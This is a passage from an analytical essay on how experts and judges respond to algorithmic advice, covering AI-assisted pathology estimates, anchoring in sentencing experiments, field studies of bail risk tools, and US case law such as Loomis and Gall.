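In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had only ten seconds. The study therefore recorded each expert's own view, but it didn't test having experts make a prediction just before seeing the advice, because in the second round they saw the AI's estimate along with the image.

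The researchers fitted a model to the 560 estimates from the second round:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Among images with the same earlier estimate, an AI estimate 10 points higher was associated with a final estimate 4.4 points higher. With the ten-second limit, the coefficient for the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the coefficient for the person's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the AI's coefficient as anchoring and conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring.

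The coefficient alone can't show this, because a weight of about 0.5 is sensible if the AI is as accurate as the pathologist and their errors are unrelated.

Because the pathologists' own estimates were at least two weeks old, the model could also show an influence from the AI where there was none. Suppose the true percentage of tumor cells varies between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the pathologist and the AI are each typically off by 15 points. Suppose also that in the second round the pathologist ignores the AI and makes a fresh estimate, with errors unrelated to her earlier ones. The model would still give the AI a coefficient of 0.42, because the AI's number and her new estimate are both correlated with the true percentage.

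In practice, some of her errors would recur, because the same features of an image would mislead her both times. If her errors in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.5, the AI's coefficient would fall to 0.21, even though the AI still had no influence on her. These inputs are invented, but they show that part of the reported 0.44 may not be an effect of the advice. To find out how much, researchers would need a group that made both estimates without AI.

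The effect of time pressure has the same problem, because the ten-second limit also raised the average error of the pathologists' unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 points. In the invented example, a similar increase in the typical error of the first estimate, from 15 to 17, would raise the AI's coefficient from 0.42 to 0.47, even though she still ignores the AI's advice. If she does use the advice, she would be right to give it more weight when she knows she has rushed.

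With the AI, the experts' average error in estimating the share of tumor cells fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. But their results were worse around 25%, the minimum share that one kind of DNA test needs. In 38 cases, an expert moved from the correct side of that mark to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI, while in 29 cases an expert moved to the correct side, also in agreement with the AI. Some of these experts would probably have crossed the mark anyway, since a change from 26% to 24% is enough.

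### What people do when the machine contradicts them

*Beyond AI advice* reanalyzes ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. People and the AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

So people could tell good advice from bad to some extent. The researchers use signal detection theory to measure this ability separately from people's general willingness to take advice. Adoption rates of 34% and 20% give a discrimination score (d′) of about 0.43, where 0 means no ability. Given one correct and one incorrect piece of contradicting advice, someone with that score would pick the correct one about 62% of the time.

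People also changed their minds too rarely. If they had sided with the AI in every disagreement, they would have been right about 62% of the time (21 of every 34 disagreements). Their final answers were right about 52% of the time.

These figures come from studies that recorded people's own views in different ways, and for four of the datasets nobody had recorded them at all:

| How the data show what people thought without the AI | Datasets |
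|---|---|
| Each person answered, saw the advice and could revise | rearrest, fake videos, one skin-cancer study |
| The same people judged the same cases in an earlier phase or session | another skin-cancer study, colonoscopies read by experts, colonoscopies read by non-experts |
| A separate group judged the cases without the AI | beer reviews, book reviews, fake hotel reviews, news headlines |

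People predicted before seeing the AI's answer only in the first row. In the second, a doctor who simply changed her mind between sessions would count as having adopted the AI's answer. In the third, the researchers had to infer adoption by comparing people with and without the AI. For example, if 40% of people without the AI disagreed with its answer and 30% of people with it did, the adoption rate would be (40 − 30) ÷ 40, or 25%. They recorded the rate as zero whenever everyone without the AI already agreed with its answer, which understates adoption.

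The averages are therefore approximate, though they are consistent with the rearrest experiments, in which people switched in roughly a fifth of disagreements. None of this evidence compares the two orders, so it doesn't show whether seeing the advice first would have changed how well people handled disagreement.

Confidence helps explain who switches to the AI's answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw an AI's answer, followed by an explanation of it. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting its answer. For example, a 50% chance of switching would fall to about 37% with one more point of confidence. The pathologists also relied less on the AI if they had more experience or had been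 more confident in their unaided estimates.

Explanations don't reliably fix this. In the puzzle study, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50%, but adding the explanation only made people more confident. But in a separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues using law-school admission questions, people who read a language model's reasons got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answer. The AI was right 60% of the time in both groups. Even with the reasons, people answered correctly in fewer than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

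### Letting a second person settle the disagreement

With the hybrid confirmation tree, no one has to evaluate the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority answer is used.

*Beyond AI advice* tested the procedure by pairing up people's unaided answers in every possible way and calculating what the tree would have decided. The procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gains ranged from 0.2 points for beer reviews to 6.6 for fake hotel reviews. But it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

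If all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy depends only on the accuracy of the people (*h*) and of the AI (*m*):

accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*

The three terms are the probabilities that the first person and the AI are both right, that only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and that only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If each person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 66% of the time, the total is 0.396 + 0.122 + 0.158, or about 0.677.

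On average across the ten datasets, people given ordinary advice adopted the tool's answer in 34% of disagreements where the tool was right and 20% where it was wrong. At those rates, a person would be right 64.9% of the time, while someone who always copied the tool would be right 66% of the time. The tree therefore beats ordinary advice by nearly three percentage points but the tool alone by less than two, and it needs a second person in 47% of cases.

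In practice, the same cases often mislead both people and the AI, so their errors aren't independent. When the AI contradicted the first person and was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time. So the tree was about 10 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

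The next table shows the effect shared errors can have when each person is still right 60% of the time overall and the tool 66%. In the second row, half of the files create such a strong impression that both people and the tool give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. In the third row, 10% of the files mislead everyone. Errors on the remaining files are independent.

| Errors | Tree's accuracy | Cases that need a second person | Cases where the first person and the tool agree on a wrong answer |
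|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67.7% | 46.8% | 13.6% |
| Same impression in half of the files | 65.3% | 22.8% | 25.6% |
| Everyone misled by 10% of the files | 69.3% | 38.0% | 18.0% |

In the second row, the tree is less accurate than the tool alone. In the third, its accuracy improves because so many of the errors fall in cases where a vote could not have helped. But in both rows, the first person and the tool agree on more wrong answers, which the procedure accepts without further review. Agreement between a judge and a risk score would be weak reassurance if both relied on the same misleading criminal record.

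The second person's skill also matters. In the five datasets where the researchers could compare individuals with and without advice, the tree was 5.6 to 17 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the second person was a strong performer, depending on the first person's skill. It was 1 to 3.3 points less accurate when the second person was a weak performer.

A second opinion has a different effect when the decision-maker simply sees it next to the AI's. Lu and colleagues tested this with laypeople judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. Those who always saw a second opinion followed the AI's mistakes less often but also rejected more of its correct answers, and their accuracy didn't clearly change. It made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. When people could choose whether to ask for one, those who asked sometimes avoided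 mistakes without rejecting more good advice, but only if the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. The prediction-first radiologists asked for fewer second opinions when they disagreed with the AI, so calling in a second person automatically has an advantage over doing so only on request.

### From the clinic to the courtroom

Judges who predict first will probably keep their answers more often than online workers did, because experience and confidence both make people less responsive to advice. But how much they change their answers may depend on whether the court asks for a percentage or a yes-or-no answer. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.54, more than laypeople gave the tool in the rearrest experiment. The radiologists, who had to decide whether each finding was present, rarely changed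 their answers. Laypeople in the rearrest experiment also revised percentages much more readily than yes-or-no answers.

The accuracy gains in medicine are less likely to carry over to judges. Several of the medical AI systems were clearly more accurate than the doctors using them, so doctors who ignored the advice were much less accurate than they could have been. Risk assessment instruments are much weaker. In the example where the judge is 60% accurate and the tool is 66% accurate, a judge who always ignored the tool would be only six points less accurate than one who always copied it. The gap could be smaller for a judge with useful information that the tool lacks.

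The hybrid confirmation tree could be used to decide whether a defendant is likely to be rearrested. A second judge could also settle a disagreement over whether a burglar should get 24 or 36 months, but no later event can show which sentence was correct, so there would be no reason to call the result more accurate.

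## Working judges: sentencing anchors and risk tools in use

Legal professionals give longer sentences after seeing a higher number, even when they know the number is random. Yet judges often change their decisions very little when courts give them a risk score that predicts rearrest better than chance. The effect of random numbers gives a judge good reason to settle her view before she sees a score, but the order may make little difference if real scores hardly affect decisions.

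### Sentences and random numbers

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether irrelevant numbers influence legal professionals' sentencing decisions. In one experiment, practicing judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience considered the case of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. According to Englich's *Blind or Biased?* (2006), they read the case file and the relevant passages of the penal code, then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions made clear that the demand was random. Participants said whether it was too low, too high or about right, and then chose their own sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand chose longer sentences than those who saw the three-month one.

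Some participants may not have believed that the number was random, so the researchers had another group, junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, produce it by rolling dice loaded to give a three or a nine. Afterwards, 79% of this group said the demand was not relevant to their sentence, but those with the higher number again gave longer sentences. In related studies, experienced judges were as susceptible as junior lawyers and felt much more certain about their sentences.

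The anchor does not have to come from a legal expert. Englich describes similar results when a journalist asked judges whether the sentence would be above or below a given figure, either one year or three years, and when a spectator in the courtroom shouted "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" In another study, experienced trial judges gave sentences closer to the one demanded by a first-year computer science student.

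The participants with the shoplifting case were still anchored, even though they had read the whole file before they saw the demand. If anchoring comes from selective recall, reading the file first should have protected them. Everyone also had to consider whether the demand was too high or too low, which made them weigh the number and may have strengthened its effect. Risk reports don't include such a question. Nobody wrote down a sentence before seeing the demand, so we can't tell from these experiments whether doing so would have helped.

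*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, reports studies of more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Misleading numbers affected both the criminal sentences and the damages that judges chose in hypothetical cases. Judges also imposed shorter sentences when they had to give them in months instead of years, so a court that asks for a provisional sentence could influence the answer by its choice of unit. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several other anchoring experiments on judges and jurors, along with a meta-analysis of anchoring in legal decisions, so the evidence for anchoring doesn't depend on one laboratory's results.

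In real trials, the most prominent number is usually the prosecutor's demand. Englich cites two analyses of court files in which judges gave these demands heavy weight. That could be sensible, since prosecutors presumably ask for more in worse cases. But in the experiments, the demand had an effect even though everyone read the same file. It influenced even defense lawyers, who moved their own recommendations toward it without seeming to notice. Englich suggests that defendants might do better if the defense could give its closing argument first.

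Withholding the risk score until a judge has written a provisional sentence would keep the score from influencing that sentence. If she had already heard the prosecutor's sentencing demand, however, the demand would still act as an anchor.

### Errors in guideline calculations

Researchers can't ethically give judges false numbers in real cases, but they can study cases where judges received wrong numbers by mistake. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied errors in calculating the ranges that sentencing guidelines recommend. Suppose two burglars have the same offense and criminal record, and the guidelines should recommend 12 to 24 months for both, but a mistake on one worksheet gives the judge a range of 18 to 30 months. If judges give longer sentences to people whose ranges are too high by mistake than to similar people with correct worksheets, the wrong range is the likely cause.

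The mistakes affected sentences. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) summarizes the result as a causal effect of recommendations that were too high or too low, with other features of the case held constant. This is the nearest equivalent in real courts to the experiments with random demands, because judges saw different numbers for otherwise similar defendants.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count the study as evidence of anchoring, but trust is another possible reason. A guideline range carries official authority and is usually correct, so a judge who doesn't know about the mistake has good reason to give it weight, unlike the participants who rolled dice. Under either explanation, the man with the wrong worksheet gets a longer sentence because of an arithmetic error. His judge might have been more likely to question the range if she had already written down a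 sentence of 15 months, but the study doesn't test that.

### The trial in Dane County

The first randomized trial of a risk tool with real criminal cases took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where court employees calculated Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores for people who had just been arrested. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation based on them, and the person's age and criminal history only if the case number ended in an even digit. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

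Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. A signature bond lets a person leave jail on a promise to return to court, and a cash bond requires a deposit.

| | With the PSA (948 cases) | Without it (943 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.4% | 74.8% |
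| Cash bond of up to about $1,000 | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Larger cash bond | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Missed a court date | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| New crime | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| New violent crime | 6.3% | 5.2% |

Receiving the PSA printout made almost no difference to bail decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. With this many cases, the trial could still have missed a change of about four percentage points in the use of signature bonds. A small average effect might also combine larger effects in opposite directions. Signature bonds were more common for women when the judge had the PSA (83.8% against 79.1%) and less common for men (71.8% against 73.6%). Either difference could easily be due to chance, and Imai and colleagues call the evidence on gender only suggestive.

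Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in a 2025 analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time when it was available. The tool may still have had little influence. If the PSA had recommended signature bonds in three-quarters of cases, and the judge had granted them equally often without looking at it, decisions and recommendations would have matched 62.5% of the time by chance. The analysis also found no significant change in how often the judge detained people unnecessarily or released people who went on to offend.

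The same analysis found that following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more errors than the judge's unaided decisions, mostly through unnecessary cash bail. So giving the tool little weight was probably reasonable in this court, and a procedure that made the judge follow it more closely could have made decisions worse.

The trial's 1,891 cases give much less information about judges in general than their number suggests, because only one judge took part, as Raji and Liu (2025) note in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They also argue that a trial that shows a judge scores in half of her cases may understate the effect of showing them in every case, because people prefer to decide all their cases in the same way. In the simplest version of their model, a judge starts following the scores once she has seen them in more than a certain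 share of cases. If that share is 60%, she ignores every score during the trial, then follows every score once the court uses the tool in all cases.

Raji and Liu simulated the consequences with the Dane County data, but nobody knows whether the actual judge behaved this way. In Noti and Chen's online experiment, people gave more weight to a tool when they saw its estimates only occasionally, the opposite of what this model assumes. A judge could also learn something from the scores in even-numbered cases and use it in odd-numbered ones. That would shrink the difference between the groups even if the tool had changed how she decided all her cases.

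### Kentucky's recommendations

Kentucky judges already heard each defendant's risk level before a new law added a recommendation to it. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper on recommendations, describes the process. A court officer scored each defendant on a checklist, with totals from 0 to 24. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, the officer phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged incident, and said whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge decided on bail in a few minutes.

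From June 8, 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for high-risk cases. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer only a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The way the risk level was calculated did not change.

Albright compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. About 90% of the cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law only 32% of all defendants avoided money bail. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate of release without money bail rose by 15 to 20 percentage points when the law took effect. The rate for high-risk defendants did not rise similarly, so a general change in the courts is unlikely to be the cause.

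Albright's 2025 version lowers the estimated increase in lenient decisions for marginal cases, those just below the high-risk line, from 50% to between 30% and 40%. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not been doing. To find out how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at people with about five or six points. These people are nearly identical, but the judge hears "low" for five points and "moderate" for six, so a sudden change in bail decisions between them shows that judges are using the level. By this method, judges had used it in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% gives the lower estimate.

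Recommendations can affect decisions elsewhere too. Albright cites Hausman (2024), who found that releases by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The predictions changed at the same time, so the recommendations may not account for the whole drop.

Judges in Kentucky already knew each defendant's risk level, so Albright argues that the recommendation gave them little new information. It gave them practically none about people who were charged only with misdemeanors and had no risk factors, but release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group. This fits the explanation that a recommendation protects judges from blame. In Kentucky, judges could share that blame with the legislature that wrote the recommendation.

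In Albright's model, the judge compares two expected losses. The expected loss from setting money bail is the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, multiplied by the judge's loss from jailing him. The expected loss from release is the chance that he misses court or reoffends, multiplied by the blame she would get. Suppose half of defendants can't pay, and the judge loses 1 unit from jailing someone and 4 from being blamed. She will release anyone whose risk she puts below 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the limit rises to 25%, so she now releases a man whose risk she puts at 20%, even though her estimate hasn't changed.

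Anecdotes from other places give this some support. Albright quotes a report that New York judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail killed six people, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had been inconsistent with the risk assessment. But Kentucky judges may also have changed their decisions because the legislature had told them what it wanted, or because it was easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Any of these explanations would produce the same rise in lenient decisions.

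In the 2024 version, Albright found that the recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. A tool that gives two defendants the same recommendation can therefore still widen a racial gap if their judges respond to it differently.

### Judges who depart from the tool

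Judges might depart from recommendations because they have information the tool doesn't use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large US city in the mid-Atlantic region. For each defendant, the city's bail judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained the facts behind the scores and details the tool didn't use, such as a full description of the charges.

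A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends will often depart from it, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

The records don't show what the detained people would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. Cases in the city went to judges more or less by chance, and some judges released many more people than others. The lenient judges' cases show what happens when some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed are released, and the researchers extended the trend to the people whom almost no judge released.

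Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they departed from it. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their departures at random. On average, the judges' departures raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They departed from it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar records, but they made better use of information the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will come back to court. After hearing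 a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they detained more low-risk people.

More and less accurate judges had similar years of experience, political affiliations and demographics, though the more accurate ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that these differences are only suggestive because the sample had 62 judges. A court would find it hard to guess in advance which judges should have more freedom to disagree with the tool.

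Other research suggests that bail judges often misuse what they know. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when it was serious. A statistical model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did. The model applied their usual policy consistently from case to case, so the judges' inconsistency must have made their decisions somewhat less accurate.

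A judge's prediction, recorded before seeing the tool's score, would contain some of the same inconsistency. But it would show whether the judge's poor departures come from poor predictions or from insisting on good predictions in the wrong cases. Angelova and colleagues can't separate the two because they observed only the decisions judges made after receiving the report.

Stevenson and Doleac studied a sentencing tool in Virginia that recommended some low-risk people for alternatives to prison. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize the study, judges often departed from the recommendations, and the tool's influence fell over time. Defendants' age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient departures. Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied.

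Judges who are lenient toward a man with a job might be misjudging his risk, or they might believe prison would do him more harm. Virginia's judges could legitimately consider both risk and harm, whereas the mid-Atlantic bail judges could consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. The racial difference is harder to defend. Albright also cites work by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan as evidence that a defendant's socioeconomic status can affect how people respond to an algorithm.

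Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the Virginia tool. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but slightly more people would have reoffended. They assumed that the people who had gone to prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned the more dangerous people at each score, based on things the tool couldn't detect, the true increase would be larger.

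### Why random numbers might move judges more than risk scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too much. This fits the Dane County and Virginia results, but their review doesn't discuss the Kentucky study, which found one of the larger effects. They also describe the average effect in 22 observational studies as small. In those studies, introducing a tool multiplied the odds of incarceration by 0.63 on average, which would lower a jail rate of 50% to 39%. This may overstate the effect, since more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

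So the contrast between random numbers and risk scores is probably smaller than it looks. The studies also make different comparisons. Englich and colleagues compared a demand of nine months with one of three. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues compared decisions made with the real score and decisions made without it, so increases and decreases could cancel out, as they may have when online workers saw real COMPAS scores. Cancelling out can't be the whole explanation, because Imai and colleagues also compared decisions for people with the same score and found only small overall differences.

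Advice may influence judges more when it is in the same units as their decision. A prosecutor's demand for nine months is in the same unit as the sentence, but a risk score of 4 out of 6 is not a number of months or dollars. Englich notes that the effect of an anchor depends on whether it concerns the same quality as the later judgment. On this view, a recommended sentence or bail condition should influence judges more than a risk score does. The findings on mistaken guideline ranges and on Kentucky's recommendations are consistent with this, as is a result from the mid-Atlantic city, where release rates dropped sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

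Dane County doesn't fit so well, since the judge there also received a recommendation. This may be because about three-quarters of defendants were already getting signature bonds without the PSA, so a lenient recommendation could change fewer decisions than in Kentucky. Kentucky's recommendation was also backed by a new law, which would protect judges from blame better than a printout.

Kentucky judges also had fewer other opinions to consider. Prosecutors there don't review a case before the bail decision, and defendants aren't on the call. In other courts, a prosecutor's request may reduce the tool's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from 1975 in which bail judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule using two factors best described how 75.5% of the participating judges decided on bail.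 A judge who decides on one or two familiar facts may never consider the score, whatever she thinks of it. No one has tested whether this explains the difference between Kentucky and Dane County.

Distrust could also lead judges to ignore scores, and experience may make them more distrustful. If a tool recommends release and the person commits a crime, the judge may hear about it, but she never finds out when the tool recommends detention for someone who would have stayed out of trouble. So the errors she sees will mostly be recommendations that were too lenient. One of Raji and Liu's models is a judge who loses trust after seeing errors, and such a loss could explain why the Virginia tool's influence faded. But nobody seems to have measured Virginia judges' trust over time, and a new policy can also lose influence because people stop paying attention to it.

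Judges may be especially likely to discount statistics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, found that judges give too little weight to how common something is in general. A risk score is mostly that kind of information, since it describes how often people with similar records were arrested again. A demand for a nine-month sentence, by contrast, sounds like a judgment about the particular defendant, even if the number was chosen by rolling dice.

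The idea that judges ignore scores because their own judgment is better has the weakest support as a general explanation. It was true of about one judge in ten in the mid-Atlantic city. It may also be true of the judge in Dane County, whose unaided decisions were better than the PSA's recommendations.

### When judges saw the advice

None of these field studies varied the order in which a judge received the tool's advice and formed her own view. The differences they studied were of other kinds:

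| Study | What differed between cases | How the judge received the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County | whether the judge received the PSA | on a printout, in half of the cases |
| Kentucky | whether a recommendation came with the risk level | by phone, with the facts of the case |
| Mid-Atlantic city | which judge decided the case | in one report, with the facts of the case |
| Virginia | whether the tool was in use | as a recommendation at sentencing |
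| Guideline errors | whether the recommended range was correct | as a recommended sentence |

The researchers also had no record of what judges thought before they received the advice. In Dane County, the cases without a printout show only how the judge decided on average when she had no score. Albright points out that Kentucky's records don't even show what the officer and the judge discussed. Some officers may have described the incident first and others the risk level, and a judge may have decided before hearing both.

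Judges with a written report could also choose what to read first, as some of Green and Chen's online participants did. A judge in the mid-Atlantic city could read the charges and criminal record before the scores, or start with the recommendation. If many judges already form a view before seeing the advice, requiring everyone to do so would change little.

A court could use Dane County's method to test whether it matters when a judge sees the risk score. The clerk would give the judge a printout in every case, and the last digit of the case number would determine whether she received it with the file or after recording a provisional decision. A trial with only one judge would again show little about how other judges would respond. It would also need many cases. The Dane County trial had nearly 1,900 and could still have missed a four-point effect from showing the score at all, and the effect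 of changing when the judge sees it might well be smaller.

The studies of tools in use also provide little evidence about advice from language models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention these models mainly as a future way to predict behavior from unstructured material such as clinical reports. Unlike a risk score, a sentence proposed by a model would give the judge a figure in the same unit as her own decision, such as 30 months, along with reasons. The sentencing experiments may be a better guide to how she would respond than the trial in Dane County, although the participants who rolled dice were given no reasons for the number and knew it was meaningless.

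## What the law says a sentencing judge must consider first

The kind of recommendation determines whether a judge may settle on a sentence before seeing it. Wisconsin's highest court lets judges consider a risk score at sentencing but doesn't tell them when to read it. In US federal courts, the law requires judges to start every sentencing from a recommended range of months, so a judge who wants to form a view before seeing the range needs a legal argument for doing so.

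### What *Loomis* required

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) limits how judges in that state may use COMPAS scores at sentencing. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The presentence report, which describes the offender for the judge, included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk scores. The sentence was eleven years, six of them in prison.

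Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check their accuracy because the company kept its formula secret, that they described groups rather than him, and that they took his gender into account. The court rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. Judges may still consider it when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether supervision would work, or setting its conditions.

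These rules are hard to apply together. If a judge chooses probation over prison partly because of a low score, the score has affected whether the person goes to prison, even if other factors mattered more.

The court also required a written warning in any presentence report that contains COMPAS scores. It must list these limits and should explain that:

- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors;
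- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- the tool was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

When Engel and Grgić-Hlača later tested such warnings, bail decisions didn't change.

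The requirement closest to independent judgment is that the judge must explain which factors other than the risk score "independently support the sentence imposed." This rule covers the reasons she gives but not when she sees the score. She could read "high risk" on the first page, notice every failure on supervision because of it, and then cite those failures as independent support. Her explanation would satisfy the rule even if she would have chosen a different sentence without the score.

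At a later hearing, the judge who sentenced Loomis said he had first identified the important facts in Loomis's history and offenses, then turned to COMPAS, which supported his evaluation. He said he would have given exactly the same sentence without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight.

The judge may have been right, but he gave this account after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and he had no earlier note to support it. Most of the junior lawyers who rolled loaded dice also said the number was irrelevant to their sentences. The agreement between the judge and COMPAS was not strong confirmation either, because both relied heavily on Loomis's criminal record, which included 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody on parole.

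Chief Justice Roggensack wrote in a concurring opinion that judges may consider COMPAS, meaning weigh the score along with other factors, but may not rely on it, meaning depend on it. Justice Abrahamson joined the majority but would also have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Neither opinion addresses when the judge should see the score.

A provisional sentence, written down before the judge sees the risk score, would help an appeal court tell whether the judge relied on the score or only considered it. If a judge writes down 24 months, then sees a high score and imposes 36 months, and nothing else changed in between, the score seems to have affected the severity of the sentence, which *Loomis* forbids. But because an appeal court could use the first figure this way, judges would have a reason not to write one down, or to keep it even when they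 have doubts about it.

### When a judge has to consider the score

*Loomis* permits judges to use a risk score, but some states require them to consider one. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 survey of state laws, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider risk assessment results, and Washington required them to do so if an assessment was available. West Virginia required probation officers to assess risk but let judges decide whether to use the results.

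A judge who must consider a score can normally choose when to read it. A Kentucky judge complies with the rule if she writes down a provisional sentence, reads the assessment and then reconsiders, but she breaks it if she refuses to read the assessment.

The defense, however, needs the score early. Loomis lost partly because he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge and could argue that the scores were wrong. A court could delay showing the judge the score, but it would have to give the defendant time to challenge the score before sentencing.

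### The starting point in federal courts

The Federal Sentencing Guidelines turn the details of the offense and the defendant's criminal history into a recommended range of months. The guidelines used to be binding, but since *United States v. Booker* (2005) they have been advisory. Judges must also consider the other factors in a federal statute, section 3553(a), including the defendant's character, the purposes of punishment and the need to avoid unjustified differences between sentences.

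The procedure comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gall v. United States* (2007). As a student, Brian Gall joined a group selling ecstasy, then left it voluntarily, finished college and started a business. The guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation. An appeals court said only extraordinary circumstances could justify such a large departure. The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the sentence.

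*Gall* requires judges to begin by calculating the range correctly. They then hear arguments from both sides and consider all the statutory factors, without presuming that the range is reasonable. They may sentence outside the range, but they must explain the sentence they choose and give stronger reasons for a larger departure. An appeals court can treat a missing or incorrect calculation as a procedural error.

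In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how much that starting point matters. When Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud, the guidelines recommended 37 to 46 months for his conduct. By the time he was sentenced, they recommended 70 to 87, and he received 70. The Court held that using the newer range violated the constitutional ban on increasing punishment after the crime. Although the range was only advisory, it created a significant risk of a longer sentence because the federal sentencing system aims to keep sentences "anchored by the Guidelines."

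The government argued that the guidelines were no more binding than a policy paper. The court replied that a judge doesn't commit an error by failing to consult a policy paper and doesn't have to justify how far she departs from one.

The differences between a guideline range and a risk score are therefore legal as well as practical:

| | Federal guideline range | COMPAS score under *Loomis* |
|---|---|---|
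| What it gives the judge | a range of months | a risk level from 1 to 10 |
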